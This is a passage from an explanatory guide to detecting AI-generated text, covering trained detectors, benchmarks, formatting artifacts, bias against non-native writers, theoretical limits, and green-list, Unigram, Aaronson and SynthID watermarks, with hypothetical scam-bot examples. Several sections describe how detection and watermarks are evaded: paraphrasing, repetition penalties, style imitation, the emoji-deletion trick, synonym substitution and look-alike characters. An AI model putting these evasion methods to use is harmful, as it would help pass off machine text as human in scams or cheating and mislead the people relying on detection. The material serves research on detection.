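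Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, and even with 100,000 the accuracy stayed at or below 98%, because most examples were too easy to teach the network anything. Emi and Spero therefore searched for the texts that it got wrong:

1. Train a first classifier on about 40,000 examples of each kind of writing.
2. Run it over a pool of human documents, all from 2021 or earlier.
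3. Take up to 10,000 documents of each kind that it wrongly flags.
4. Generate a machine counterpart for each, add both texts to the training set, and train again.
5. Repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents held out from this process, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia text. The method also offers a way to fix the problem Binoculars had with the US Constitution, because a classifier can learn from its mistakes that a famous, predictable text is human.

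The full pool held about 28 million documents, including 15 million reviews and 7 million book passages but only 23,000 pieces of student writing and 16,000 emails. Emi and Spero list no private chat messages. To test the detector on an unfamiliar kind of writing, they left email out of the training set. The detector then wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in the Enron collection and missed around 2% of machine-written emails.

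### The company's figures and outside tests

Pangram's own figures are now much better than those of 2024. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* gives the company's results for Pangram 4, which caught 99.66% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 0.0041% of human ones, or about one in 24,000. The abstract of the *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives an AUC of 0.9916. These numbers can't all come from one test, because a detector with those two rates has an AUC of at least 0.9965. The reported AUC presumably comes from a harder set of texts.

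The most detailed university evaluation comes from Chicago. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching passage for every one. At a threshold of 0.5, three commercial detectors made these errors:

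| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, lowest and highest of the four generators |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37.3% |

Zero errors in 1,992 passages is a strong result, but it can't confirm the company's current rate of 0.0041%. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.15% would still make no errors on that many passages about one time in twenty. To support the 0.0041% rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 73,000 human-written documents with no false positives. The evaluation also predates Pangram 4.

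Passages under 50 words are closer to what the investigator has. Pangram's false positive rate on these reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and its AUC ranged from 0.963 to 1 across genres and generators. Only 160 of these short passages were human-written, so one or two mistakes could noticeably change a genre's rate. Originality.ai returned a length error for some of the short passages.

Pangram's website also cites a University of Maryland study as third-party verification. Jenna Russell's name is on both that study and the company's 2026 technical report, so the Chicago evaluation, whose authors declare no conflict of interest, is more independent evidence. A small check is consistent with that evaluation. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a teacher ran the detector on 278 student responses written before ChatGPT's release, and it rated all of them human.

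The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on text from the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages of roughly 500 words, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When the prompts were as plain as "Write a short story about a lost dog", each detector missed at most two of 297 machine passages.

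Epoch AI then showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram now missed 10% of the machine texts, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations in that category, though that figure comes from only 33 passages. An operator does much the same thing by pasting a few real messages into Dana's system prompt.

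Text from new generators can also evade a detector until its developer retrains it. In May 2026, Pangram (2026) told users that its detector had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released an update. Two months later, Pangram's *AI Detector* page listed 99.8% accuracy on Claude Opus 5 and 99.6% on GPT-5.6. A detector's accuracy therefore depends partly on the age of the version, and the company needs fresh samples whenever a new model appears.

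### RAID and the choice of threshold

Before 2024, developers mostly tested detectors on collections they had made themselves. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a shared benchmark of more than 6 million machine-generated texts. They took about 15,000 human documents from eight sources, including news, recipes and Reddit posts, and had 11 models write counterparts under several sampling settings. They also made copies disguised in 11 ways, such as by misspelling words or swapping in synonyms.

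Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the human documents. These are the percentages of undisguised machine texts that a selection of detectors then caught:

| Detector | Type | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | MPT-30B | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on GPT-2 | Trained | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 52.6 | 56.7 |
| RADAR | Trained | 64.7 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 70.9 |
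| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood | 72.1 | 96.1 | 73.9 | 45.3 | 73.6 |
| Binoculars | Likelihood | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 45.2 | 79.6 |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 38.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 24.8 | 66.5 |
| Originality.ai | Commercial | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 58.1 | 85.0 |

The RoBERTa detector almost always caught text from the model it was trained to detect, but it missed two-thirds of GPT-4's texts. Binoculars was not trained on text from any of these generators, yet it did better overall than every open trained detector. However, it caught fewer than half of the texts from MPT-30B, an open model without chat training. GPTZero caught even fewer of MPT-30B's texts, though it caught nearly all of ChatGPT's.

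Sampling settings also made a large difference. Anyone who runs an open model can add a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Adding one cut detection by up to 38 percentage points. On news, Binoculars caught every GPT-4 text in its best setting and 0.1% of Mistral texts in its worst, which combined random sampling with the penalty.

Fixing the false positive rate at 5% matters because a developer's default threshold can produce almost any rate. *Who Writes What* (2025) repeats a calculation from RAID in which every detector flags scores above 0.5. At that threshold, GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT 23.2%, a small RoBERTa model trained on GPT-2 text 6.6%, and Binoculars none. In Jabarian and Imas's test, a RoBERTa detector of the same description flagged 95% of human passages at the same threshold. The gap between 6.6% and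 95% is hard to explain by the choice of texts alone, and Jabarian and Imas's figures for that detector are a poor guide to trained detectors in general.

### New generators and mixed writing

Later studies found the same dependence on training data. Baidya and colleagues trained networks on one of two text collections and found that they lost accuracy when tested on the other. They also tested detectors on text from five open models that none had been trained on, and concluded that no method stayed reliable across both new generators and new subjects.

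Text that a person and a model wrote together is harder to detect. In *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, Khan and Andrews (2026) tested existing detectors on human openings that a model had continued and on human drafts that a model had polished. They measured the AUC below a false positive rate of 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For continued texts, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.684 and Binoculars 0.657, while RADAR, the best of the ready-made trained detectors, scored 0.547. On the usual version of this scale, these scores mean catching an average of about 37%, 32% and 10% of the continued texts. For polished drafts, Fast-DetectGPT's score fell to 0.605, or about 21%.

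Khan and Andrews's own detector combines writing style, likelihood scores and document structure, and is trained on 32 human and 32 machine examples. It scored 0.612 on continued texts, below both likelihood detectors, and 0.610 on polished ones, barely above Fast-DetectGPT. A RoBERTa network trained on the same examples scored lower on both.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *C-HAT-Bench*, varied the machine's share of the work in Chinese. From 5,000 human texts they produced about 240,000 variants with six models and ran 17 ready-made detectors on whole documents. In the reference condition, a model continued a text from its first 30 tokens. The average AUC was 12% lower when people and models had shared the writing in other ways:

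| What the model did | Binoculars | BLOOMZ-3B (trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued from the first 30 tokens | 0.874 | 0.979 |
| Replaced 15–35% of the text, at the end | 0.634 | 0.808 |
| Replaced 15–35%, in scattered places | 0.579 | 0.746 |
| Lightly rewrote a human text | 0.626 | 0.668 |
| Wrote from a short task description | 0.867 | 0.998 |
| Wrote from the description plus the key content | 0.794 | 0.786 |

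The model wrote every word of the text in the last two rows, but giving it the key content of a human original still lowered the trained detector's AUC from 0.998 to 0.786. A scam operator who gives Dana the story about her uncle in detail may therefore make her reply harder to detect, even if a machine wrote all of it.

Since version 3.0, Pangram has scored how much a model contributed to a text instead of giving only a verdict of human, machine or mixed. That would help Dana distinguish a bot from a person who runs each message through a grammar tool.

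Machine paraphrasing further reduces detection rates. After a commercial paraphrasing tool rewrote the machine-generated passages in the Chicago test, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Originality.ai missed around 5% of longer texts and up to 21% of shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

### Wikipedia editing

Wikipedia's volunteers use models to write a paragraph from sources, summarise a page or make a biased sentence neutral, but rarely to write a whole article. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on these tasks, using 152,910 machine texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. It reports accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing gives 50%, and it doesn't fix the false positive rate.

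Four detectors that had done well on RAID, including Binoculars and RADAR, were more than 93% accurate on articles generated with the prompt "Write a Wikipedia article about" a given title. Their accuracy on the editing tasks was between 47% and 73%. The comparison used English texts from one generator, GPT-4o.

Quaremba and colleagues recovered much of the loss by training mDeBERTa, a multilingual network similar to RoBERTa, on examples of each task. On English opening paragraphs, it averaged 89.0% across six generators, while Binoculars reached 57.8% even with a threshold tuned for the task. On single sentences that a model had rewritten to be neutral, mDeBERTa scored 63.4% and Binoculars 51.9%. On whole paragraphs of the same kind, which contain more text to classify, mDeBERTa reached 80.6%.

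Likelihood detectors beat trained ones in Khan and Andrews's test but lost to them in Quaremba and colleagues' test, and the training material explains much of the difference. The mDeBERTa detector in the second test was trained on the same editing jobs it was tested on, while Khan and Andrews used ready-made classifiers that had not been built for mixed text. When Quaremba and colleagues instead trained mDeBERTa on ordinary generated articles and reviews, it never exceeded 73.3% on English editing jobs. Training on the editing jobs carried over well to ordinary generated text. One reason for this difference was that the network trained on ordinary articles relied heavily on formatting, such as the "==" that marks a Wikipedia heading.

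### Scores that come from formatting

Formatting can account for nearly all of a benchmark result. Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten collections of scientific writing in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026). They gave a simple classifier 27 surface features, such as the rates of line breaks and punctuation, but no information about which words each text contained. On three collections of research abstracts, it scored between 0.951 and 0.997 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight. No real detector they tested scored above 0.868 on the same abstracts.

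The explanation was formatting. The human abstracts had kept the short lines of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the machine abstracts came from an interface as unbroken blocks. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. A rule that checked only for double spaces was 99% accurate on one of those collections.

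To test whether existing detectors used such clues, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones without changing any words. As a control, they applied machine-style formatting to the same texts. After subtracting the control's effect, human-style formatting reversed 42% to 58% of the correct decisions made by a public RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT answers. The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, but that range matches the drop in the detector's average score. RADAR's average score hardly changed. In a collection where the machine texts had the line breaks, the same edit shifted the RoBERTa detector in the opposite direction, as expected if it was responding to formatting.

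Removing these differences before training raised macro-F1 on clean collections from 0.33 to 0.65. The investigator should take similar care with Lukas's replies, since copying a chat out of an app can add or remove line breaks.

### False accusations against non-native writers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Emi and Spero report that the detectors were consistently biased against these writers, perhaps because of their simpler language. A likelihood detector can mistake their writing for machine-generated text because people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. A trained detector can make the same mistake if its human examples come mainly from fluent writers.

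Later detectors did much better on the same 91 essays. Emi and Spero report that an updated GPTZero wrongly flagged 7.7% of them, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag. Pangram flagged none. Its training pool included 165,000 texts by learners of English, but not these essays. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia.

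These are large improvements, but all the Pangram results come from the company itself. The Chicago and Epoch AI tests have no separate results for non-native writers, so they don't show whether the bias is gone. Someone choosing a detector for a class of language learners would do well to test it first on essays their students wrote before 2022.

### Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that better training can improve detectors only up to a point. Their limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. For any set of possible passages, a machine's passage and a person's passage each have some probability of falling in the set, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically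 identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The passages that a detector flags form such a set, so its true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Taking the best possible true positive rate at every false positive rate *u*, and adding up the area, gives

$$\text{AUC} \le \int_0^1 \min(u+\text{TV},\,1)\,du = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of machine texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models imitate people more closely.

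The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't determine how large TV is for any real collection. Strong detector performance can show that TV is large. Pangram's AUC was at least 0.9979 for every genre and generator in the Chicago test, which by the same formula requires a TV of about 0.93 or more. Weak performance doesn't show that TV is small, because a detector can miss differences that another finds. On the Wikipedia opening paragraphs, Binoculars was barely better than guessing, while mDeBERTa reached 89% accuracy on the same task. TV also depends on what the model has to write. Quaremba and colleagues cite Sadasivan's argument to explain why edited text, which stays close to a human source, should be harder to detect than free composition.

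Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can use several passages instead of one. If the passages are independent and come from the same source, TV for the whole group approaches 1 as passages are added, provided it is above 0 for a single passage. The limit on AUC rises with TV.

Suppose some feature appears in 60% of machine passages and 40% of human ones, a difference of 0.2. A detector that counts how often the feature appears has an AUC of 0.60 with one passage, 0.73 with five and 0.98 with fifty. The two papers are therefore compatible, and they differ mainly on whether an investigator can expect to have enough text.

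Detection is harder in Dana's and Lukas's cases than the calculation suggests. Five replies from one chat share a topic and a persona, and each responds to what came before, so they provide less evidence than five independent passages. A company that runs the generator can increase TV by adding a watermark instead of waiting for more text.

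## Watermarks that favour a secret set of words

A company that runs a language model can add a difference between its output and human writing instead of looking for an existing one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues do this by making the model slightly prefer some tokens over others, according to a secret rule that changes at every step. The preference is invisible in any one sentence, but someone who knows the rule can count how often a text follows it.

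### Green and red lists

The system repeats these steps for every token:

1. Compute the logits as usual.
2. Feed the preceding token and a secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. Use that number to shuffle the vocabulary. Put a share γ of it on a green list and the rest on a red list.
4. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
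5. Turn the logits into probabilities and sample.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and γ = 0.5, the green list after "uncle" has 25,000 tokens and the green list after "money" has a different 25,000, both chosen without regard to meaning.

This is the soft version. A simpler hard version bans red tokens altogether, which makes the watermark very easy to detect. A person who doesn't know the rule would write 16 green tokens in a row only once in about 65,000 attempts. But the ban applies even where only one token fits. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and the hard version would forbid it with half of all possible keys.

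The soft version mostly avoids this. If the green tokens together have probability *g* before step 4, afterwards they have

$$g' = \frac{e^{\delta} g}{1 + (e^{\delta} - 1)\,g}$$

For δ = 2, $e^{\delta}$ is about 7.4. Suppose that after "My uncle", Dana's model gives "made" and "earned" a 50% probability each, and only "earned" is green. The watermark raises the probability of "earned" to about 88%. Now suppose that after "the lazy", the model gives "dog" 99% and "cat" 1%, and only "cat" is green. The probability of "cat" rises to only 7%, so the model still writes "dog" 93 times out of 100.

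The watermark therefore depends on entropy. When many words would fit, roughly half of their probability is on green words before the watermark is applied, and about 88% of the chosen tokens end up green. If only one word fits, that word is equally likely to be green or not, so the share of green tokens stays close to the 50% expected of a human writer. Other designs have the same weakness. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) compared several schemes with mathematical guarantees and found that each guarantee assumes some minimum entropy.

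### Counting green tokens

To test a passage, the holder of the key recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Text written without knowledge of the rule should contain about γ*T* of them in *T* tokens, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}$. The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count *G* lies above that:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

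Suppose Dana's five replies have 40 tokens each, and 130 of the 200 tokens are green. With γ = 0.5, unwatermarked text would average 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. Unwatermarked text has a *z* above 4 only about three times in 100,000. A single reply with the same share of green tokens, 26 out of 40, would have a *z* of 1.9, which unwatermarked text exceeds almost 3% of the time.

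This false positive rate is calculated from the randomness of the lists, not from a sample of human writing, so it doesn't rise for people who use simple vocabulary. The main exception is repetition. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair once. The formula also slightly underestimates the false positive rate for short texts. A follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), found that a false positive rate of 0.1% required a threshold close to 4 on short passages, instead of the theoretical 3.09.

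In the original experiments, the open model OPT-1.3B continued news articles for about 200 tokens. At a threshold of 4, the test caught these shares of the watermarked texts:

| δ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 100% |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues can also predict the count from a measure they call spike entropy:

$$S = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + c\,p_k}$$

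Here *c* depends on γ and δ, and is about 0.76 when γ is 0.5 and δ is 2. With these values, *S* is 0.57 if one token has all the probability and close to 1 if the probability is spread over many tokens, and the expected number of green tokens is at least 0.88 × *T* × *S*. In the news experiment *S* averaged 0.807, so the expected number was at least 142 green tokens in 200. The actual average was 159.5.

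The misses at δ = 2 and γ = 0.5 all came from the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy. Typical failures were passages that the model had memorised and lists of sports results with fixed formatting. In the follow-up study, computer code carried the weakest watermark of any kind of text tested. Models trained to follow instructions, which probably include the one Dana runs on, are also harder to watermark because their choices are more predictable. In one experiment with the chat model Vicuna, the researchers had to raise δ to 4 to get a strong enough signal.

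### How much of the preceding text to hash

The rule does not have to depend on exactly one preceding token. Using more tokens makes the lists harder for outsiders to work out, but it also makes edits more damaging to the watermark.

An outsider can learn the lists by collecting a lot of output and counting which tokens follow which. If each list depends only on the previous token, there is one list per token in the vocabulary, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider it feasible to recover many of them at least partly. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an outsider would need about 2.5 billion tokens to map every list by brute force. If each list depends on the previous two tokens, they would need 125 trillion.

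Editing one token also damages the watermark in the tokens after it, because their lists depend on it. If the context is five tokens long, changing one token changes the next five lists, and about half of those five tokens will then be red, as in unwatermarked text. For this basic rule, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a context of only two or three tokens.

A better hash function reduces this trade-off by hashing each token of the context separately and using only the smallest result. If the context has four tokens and an editor changes one, the list stays the same three times out of four. In the follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues combined this with a rule that also hashes the candidate token. With four tokens of context, this version survived paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 better than the original one-token version, and its text was equally varied.

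In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) go to the opposite extreme with Unigram, a scheme that uses no context, so one green list applies to every position in every text. An edit can change the colour of only the token it touches. They prove that, for γ = 0.5 and a moderate number of edits *η* in a text of *n* tokens, *z* falls by at most $1.25\,\eta/\sqrt{n}$. Twenty edits to a 200-token text could therefore lower *z* by at most about 1.8.

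They compared Unigram with the one-token version on continuations of Wikipedia passages by LLaMA-7B, using δ = 2 and γ = 0.5 for both. After other models had rewritten the texts, the tests caught these shares at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Rewritten by | One token of context | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 56.5% | 86.6% |
| DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing | 38.6% | 72.9% |
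| BART, a summarising model | 34.2% | 59.0% |

Unigram's advantage was smaller on ChatGPT-rewritten answers to Reddit questions, where it scored 44.2% and the older scheme scored 32.7%.

Unigram also survives a trick that defeats schemes whose word lists depend on the preceding text. A user asks the model to put an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis. In those schemes, the list for each word depended on the emoji before it, so the detector, which has only the words, reconstructs the wrong lists. Unigram uses the same list for every word, so the detector still has the right list after the emojis are deleted.

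Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list is easier to learn, and so harder to keep secret, because green words become more common everywhere. But they argue that the knowledge is hard to exploit. When they used the complete list to replace green words with red synonyms from a dictionary, the test's AUC fell only from 1.00 to 0.84, while the text's perplexity rose from 45 to 193. Dictionary substitution is crude, though, and a language model would probably choose synonyms that harm the text less. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the list from time to time.

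A fixed list also makes the scores of human-written text less predictable. A common word such as "the" is either always green or never green, so an unlucky key can give ordinary English a surplus of green tokens. The paper's limit on false positives therefore depends on how often words repeat, and its default threshold is 6 instead of 4. The TOEFL essays that earlier detectors had wrongly flagged scored well below 6.

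Heavier rewriting mainly increases the amount of text needed to detect the watermark. If 55% of the tokens in a long rewrite are green instead of 50%, *z* reaches 4 after about 1,600 tokens. At 65%, 178 tokens are enough. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked volunteers to rewrite watermarked answers to remove the watermark, detection at a false positive rate of one in 100,000 took about 800 tokens on average, four times the length of Dana's five replies in the example above.

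### What the watermark costs in quality

Watermarking seems to reduce the quality of free-form writing only slightly, if at all, when people judge it. Zhao and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate 100 watermarked and 100 ordinary texts from 1 to 5, and the watermarked texts averaged 3.665, compared with 3.660 for the ordinary ones.

The perplexity results are less clear. *SoK* (2025), a review of watermarking methods, reports that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme raised average perplexity across four models from 3.35 to 4.03, or about 20%. In Zhao and colleagues' Reddit experiment, however, perplexity fell from 19.1 at δ = 2 to 16.1 at δ = 10. Such a strong watermark is unlikely to have improved the writing. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, and the follow-up study found that stronger watermarks made text less varied when the context was one token.

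Tasks with a correct answer are a better test. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness* (2025) found clear accuracy losses on such tasks even where perplexity had not changed significantly. In *BiMark* (2025), the soft scheme lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 21.9 to 21.4 at δ = 1 and to 19.6 at δ = 2.

Watermarking barely reduced a Llama 2 chat model's accuracy on 1,000 short trivia questions because the watermark was barely present in the answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that the model answered 52.3% correctly without a watermark and 51.7% with one, and that the watermarked answers had an average *z* of only 0.47.

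Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, removed this ambiguity by adjusting the strength until the test caught a fixed share of texts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage containing the answer to each question and compared 1,000 pairs of watermarked and ordinary answers. These are the results for the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Watermarked answers detected | Net loss of factual accuracy |
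|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 percentage points |
| 90% | 12.9 percentage points |
| 98% | 22.3 percentage points |

The ordinary answers had a perplexity of only 1.45, which left very little choice of words for hiding a signal, so reaching 90% detection presumably took a large δ. By the formula for *g′*, the probability of a wrong green token rises from 1% to 7% at δ = 2, but to 60% at δ = 5. Numbers and dates suffered most, and a sentence with the wrong date can still read well. These losses show a risk for short factual answers, but they are weaker evidence about essays or Dana's small talk, where a smaller δ is enough.

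Some of the damage occurs after the wrong word. If a watermark changes "meeting" to "session" early in an answer, the model predicts everything after it from the changed text, and Ye and colleagues found that the model then attended less to the source passage. When they left tokens from the passage's facts unwatermarked and restored detection to 90%, the loss fell from 12.9 to 2.4 points. Also boosting the model's attention to those facts reduced the loss to 0.9 points.

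Another remedy is to change how the watermark affects probabilities. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, class both the hard and soft versions as biased, because a token's average probability across all possible lists differs from its original probability under the model. Other schemes keep the two equal, and one of them, Gumbel-Max, lost 3.7 points in Ye and colleagues' test at 90% detection.

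### What each side needs

Whoever adds the watermark must control the logits while the model generates text. A company can watermark the text its model generates for every customer, so a scammer who rents the model would send watermarked messages whether or not they wanted to.

A scammer who runs an open model can leave the watermark out. The model's developer can make that harder by training the model to imitate watermarked output, which puts the preference for the secret words into its weights. The scammer would then have to alter or replace the model to remove the watermark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and kept its benchmark scores within about two points of the original's.

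To test a text, the investigator would need only the key, the hashing rule, the value of γ and the model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. The test doesn't use δ, so a company can apply a weaker watermark to code than to prose and check both in the same way. The tokeniser matters because dividing the text differently produces different lists. Replacing two letters of "Lighthouse" with identical-looking Cyrillic ones turns two tokens into nine, so a careful investigator converts such characters back before testing.

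An unknown system prompt doesn't distort this test the way it distorts a likelihood score, because the word lists stay the same. But a prompt that dictates Dana's exact wording would leave the model fewer choices and weaken the signal. Lukas's saved replies would be enough for the test if his model's owner had added a watermark and was willing to share the key or run the test.

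## Watermarks that replace the model's random choices

A green list raises the probability of some words, so it can lead Dana's model to write a wrong date. Other watermarks keep the model's probabilities and change only how the system uses them to choose each word.

Sampling needs random numbers. If the model gives "made" and "earned" a 50% probability each after "My uncle", the system can draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "made" whenever it is below 0.5. Normally the number has nothing to do with the text. A watermarking system calculates it from a secret key and the last few tokens, the same inputs a green-list system uses to shuffle the vocabulary. Someone who has the key can later recalculate the numbers and check whether the words follow them more closely than they would by chance. *CertMark* (2026), which uses this technique to hide a short message in a text, describes the technique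 as changing the source of the randomness without changing the distribution.

Each key determines in advance which word follows "My uncle". Half of all possible keys would produce "made" and the other half "earned". The watermark therefore preserves the model's probabilities on average across keys, but a company uses only one or a few keys at a time.

### Aaronson's scheme

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised the best-known version at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. As Aaronson recounts in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he gave many talks about it but never published a paper, because the field had already moved on by the time he sat down to write one. The system repeats these steps for every token:

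1. For each candidate token *v*, compute a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1 from the key, the last few tokens and *v* itself.
2. Raise $r_v$ to the power $1/p_v$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for *v*.
3. Write the token with the largest result.

With three candidates and invented numbers, a step might look like this:

| Candidate | Probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | $r^{1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
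| made | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| earned | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| saved | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The system writes "earned", although "made" is more probable. The exponent penalises unlikely tokens by exactly the right amount. The chance that $r_v^{1/p_v}$ is below some value *x* is $x^{p_v}$, and the chance that every other candidate's result is below *x* is $x^{1-p_v}$. The probability that *v* wins is therefore

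$$\int_0^1 p_v\,x^{p_v-1}\,x^{1-p_v}\,dx = p_v$$

To test a passage, the holder of the key recalculates *r* for each token that actually appears and adds up

$$S = \sum_t \ln\frac{1}{1-r_t}$$

A person's words have no connection with the key, so each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Watermarked tokens tend to have a high *r* and add more. When two tokens are equally likely, the system always writes the one with the larger *r*, which adds 1.5 on average. Over 100 such choices, the expected total is 150 with the watermark. Without it, the expected total is 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and only about six in a million unmarked texts would reach 150. As with green lists, this false positive rate is calculated rather than measured on a sample of human writing.

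The score depends on entropy. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give a lower limit for a watermarked text of *T* tokens:

$$E[S] \ge T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6}-1\right)H$$

Here *H* is the total entropy of the choices, measured with natural logarithms. For the 100 even choices, the limit is about 145. Where "dog" has a probability of 99% and "cat" 1%, the watermark raises the expected score by only about 0.05 per token instead of 0.5, and equally strong evidence would require roughly a hundred times as many such tokens. Aaronson gives "2+2=" as a case with almost no randomness for the watermark to use. He is more optimistic about computer code than the green-list tests would suggest, because programmers can choose variable names and write either a+b or b+a.

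When a reader of Aaronson's post asked how the test could work on a passage copied without the prompt, Aaronson replied that this was the main technical problem the scheme solved. Like the green-list test, it uses only the key and the tokens, so a hidden system prompt doesn't distort it.

After Anthropic adopted a related scheme, the technology blogger John Gruber argued that word choices could hardly carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning. Aaronson answers that there was never an original text to damage. Before sampling, there is only an enormous set of possible answers, most of them about equally good, and the scheme uses the key instead of an ordinary random number to choose among them.

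This argument covers average quality. It seems to conflict with the 3.7-point drop in factual accuracy that Ye and colleagues measured for Gumbel-Max, another name for Aaronson's scheme. Since the scheme preserves each token's probability on average over keys, the drop presumably came from the particular key, from repeated contexts, or from the settings needed to reach 90% detection.

Loss of variety is a clearer drawback. With a fixed key, the same prompt produces the same answer however high the temperature, so a user who presses "regenerate" gets identical text. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because repeating the same few words brings back the same random numbers and often the same next word.

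### SynthID-Text's tournament

Dathathri and colleagues' SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. A small version with three layers works as follows:

1. Draw eight candidates from the model's probabilities. A likely token can appear several times.
2. Use the key and the recent tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1.
3. Pair the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher value goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
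4. Give every token a new value for the next layer and pair the survivors, until one candidate remains.

Suppose the eight candidates, in pairs, are made–earned, made–saved, earned–made and made–earned:

| Layer | Value of "made" | Value of "earned" | Value of "saved" | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | earned, saved, earned, earned |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | saved, earned |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | earned |

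The system writes "earned", whose values were 1, 0 and 1. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 layers. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates for each token, so the software calculates the effect of each layer on the probabilities instead. If $g(v)$ is the value of token *v* and *G* is the total probability of all tokens with value 1, one layer changes the probability of *v* from $p(v)$ to

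$$p'(v) = p(v)\,\left[1 + g(v) - G\right]$$

Values of 0 and 1 are equally common, so $g(v)$ and *G* both average ½ over all keys, and the probabilities stay the same on average.

With one layer and two equally likely tokens, both tokens have value 1 in a quarter of cases, so the winner does too. In another quarter, both have value 0, and so does the winner. In the remaining half, only one token has value 1, and it wins three times out of four, losing only when both candidates drawn are the other token. The chosen token therefore has value 1 in 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text. If the two tokens are "dog" at 99% and "cat" at 1%, the figure is only 50.5%.

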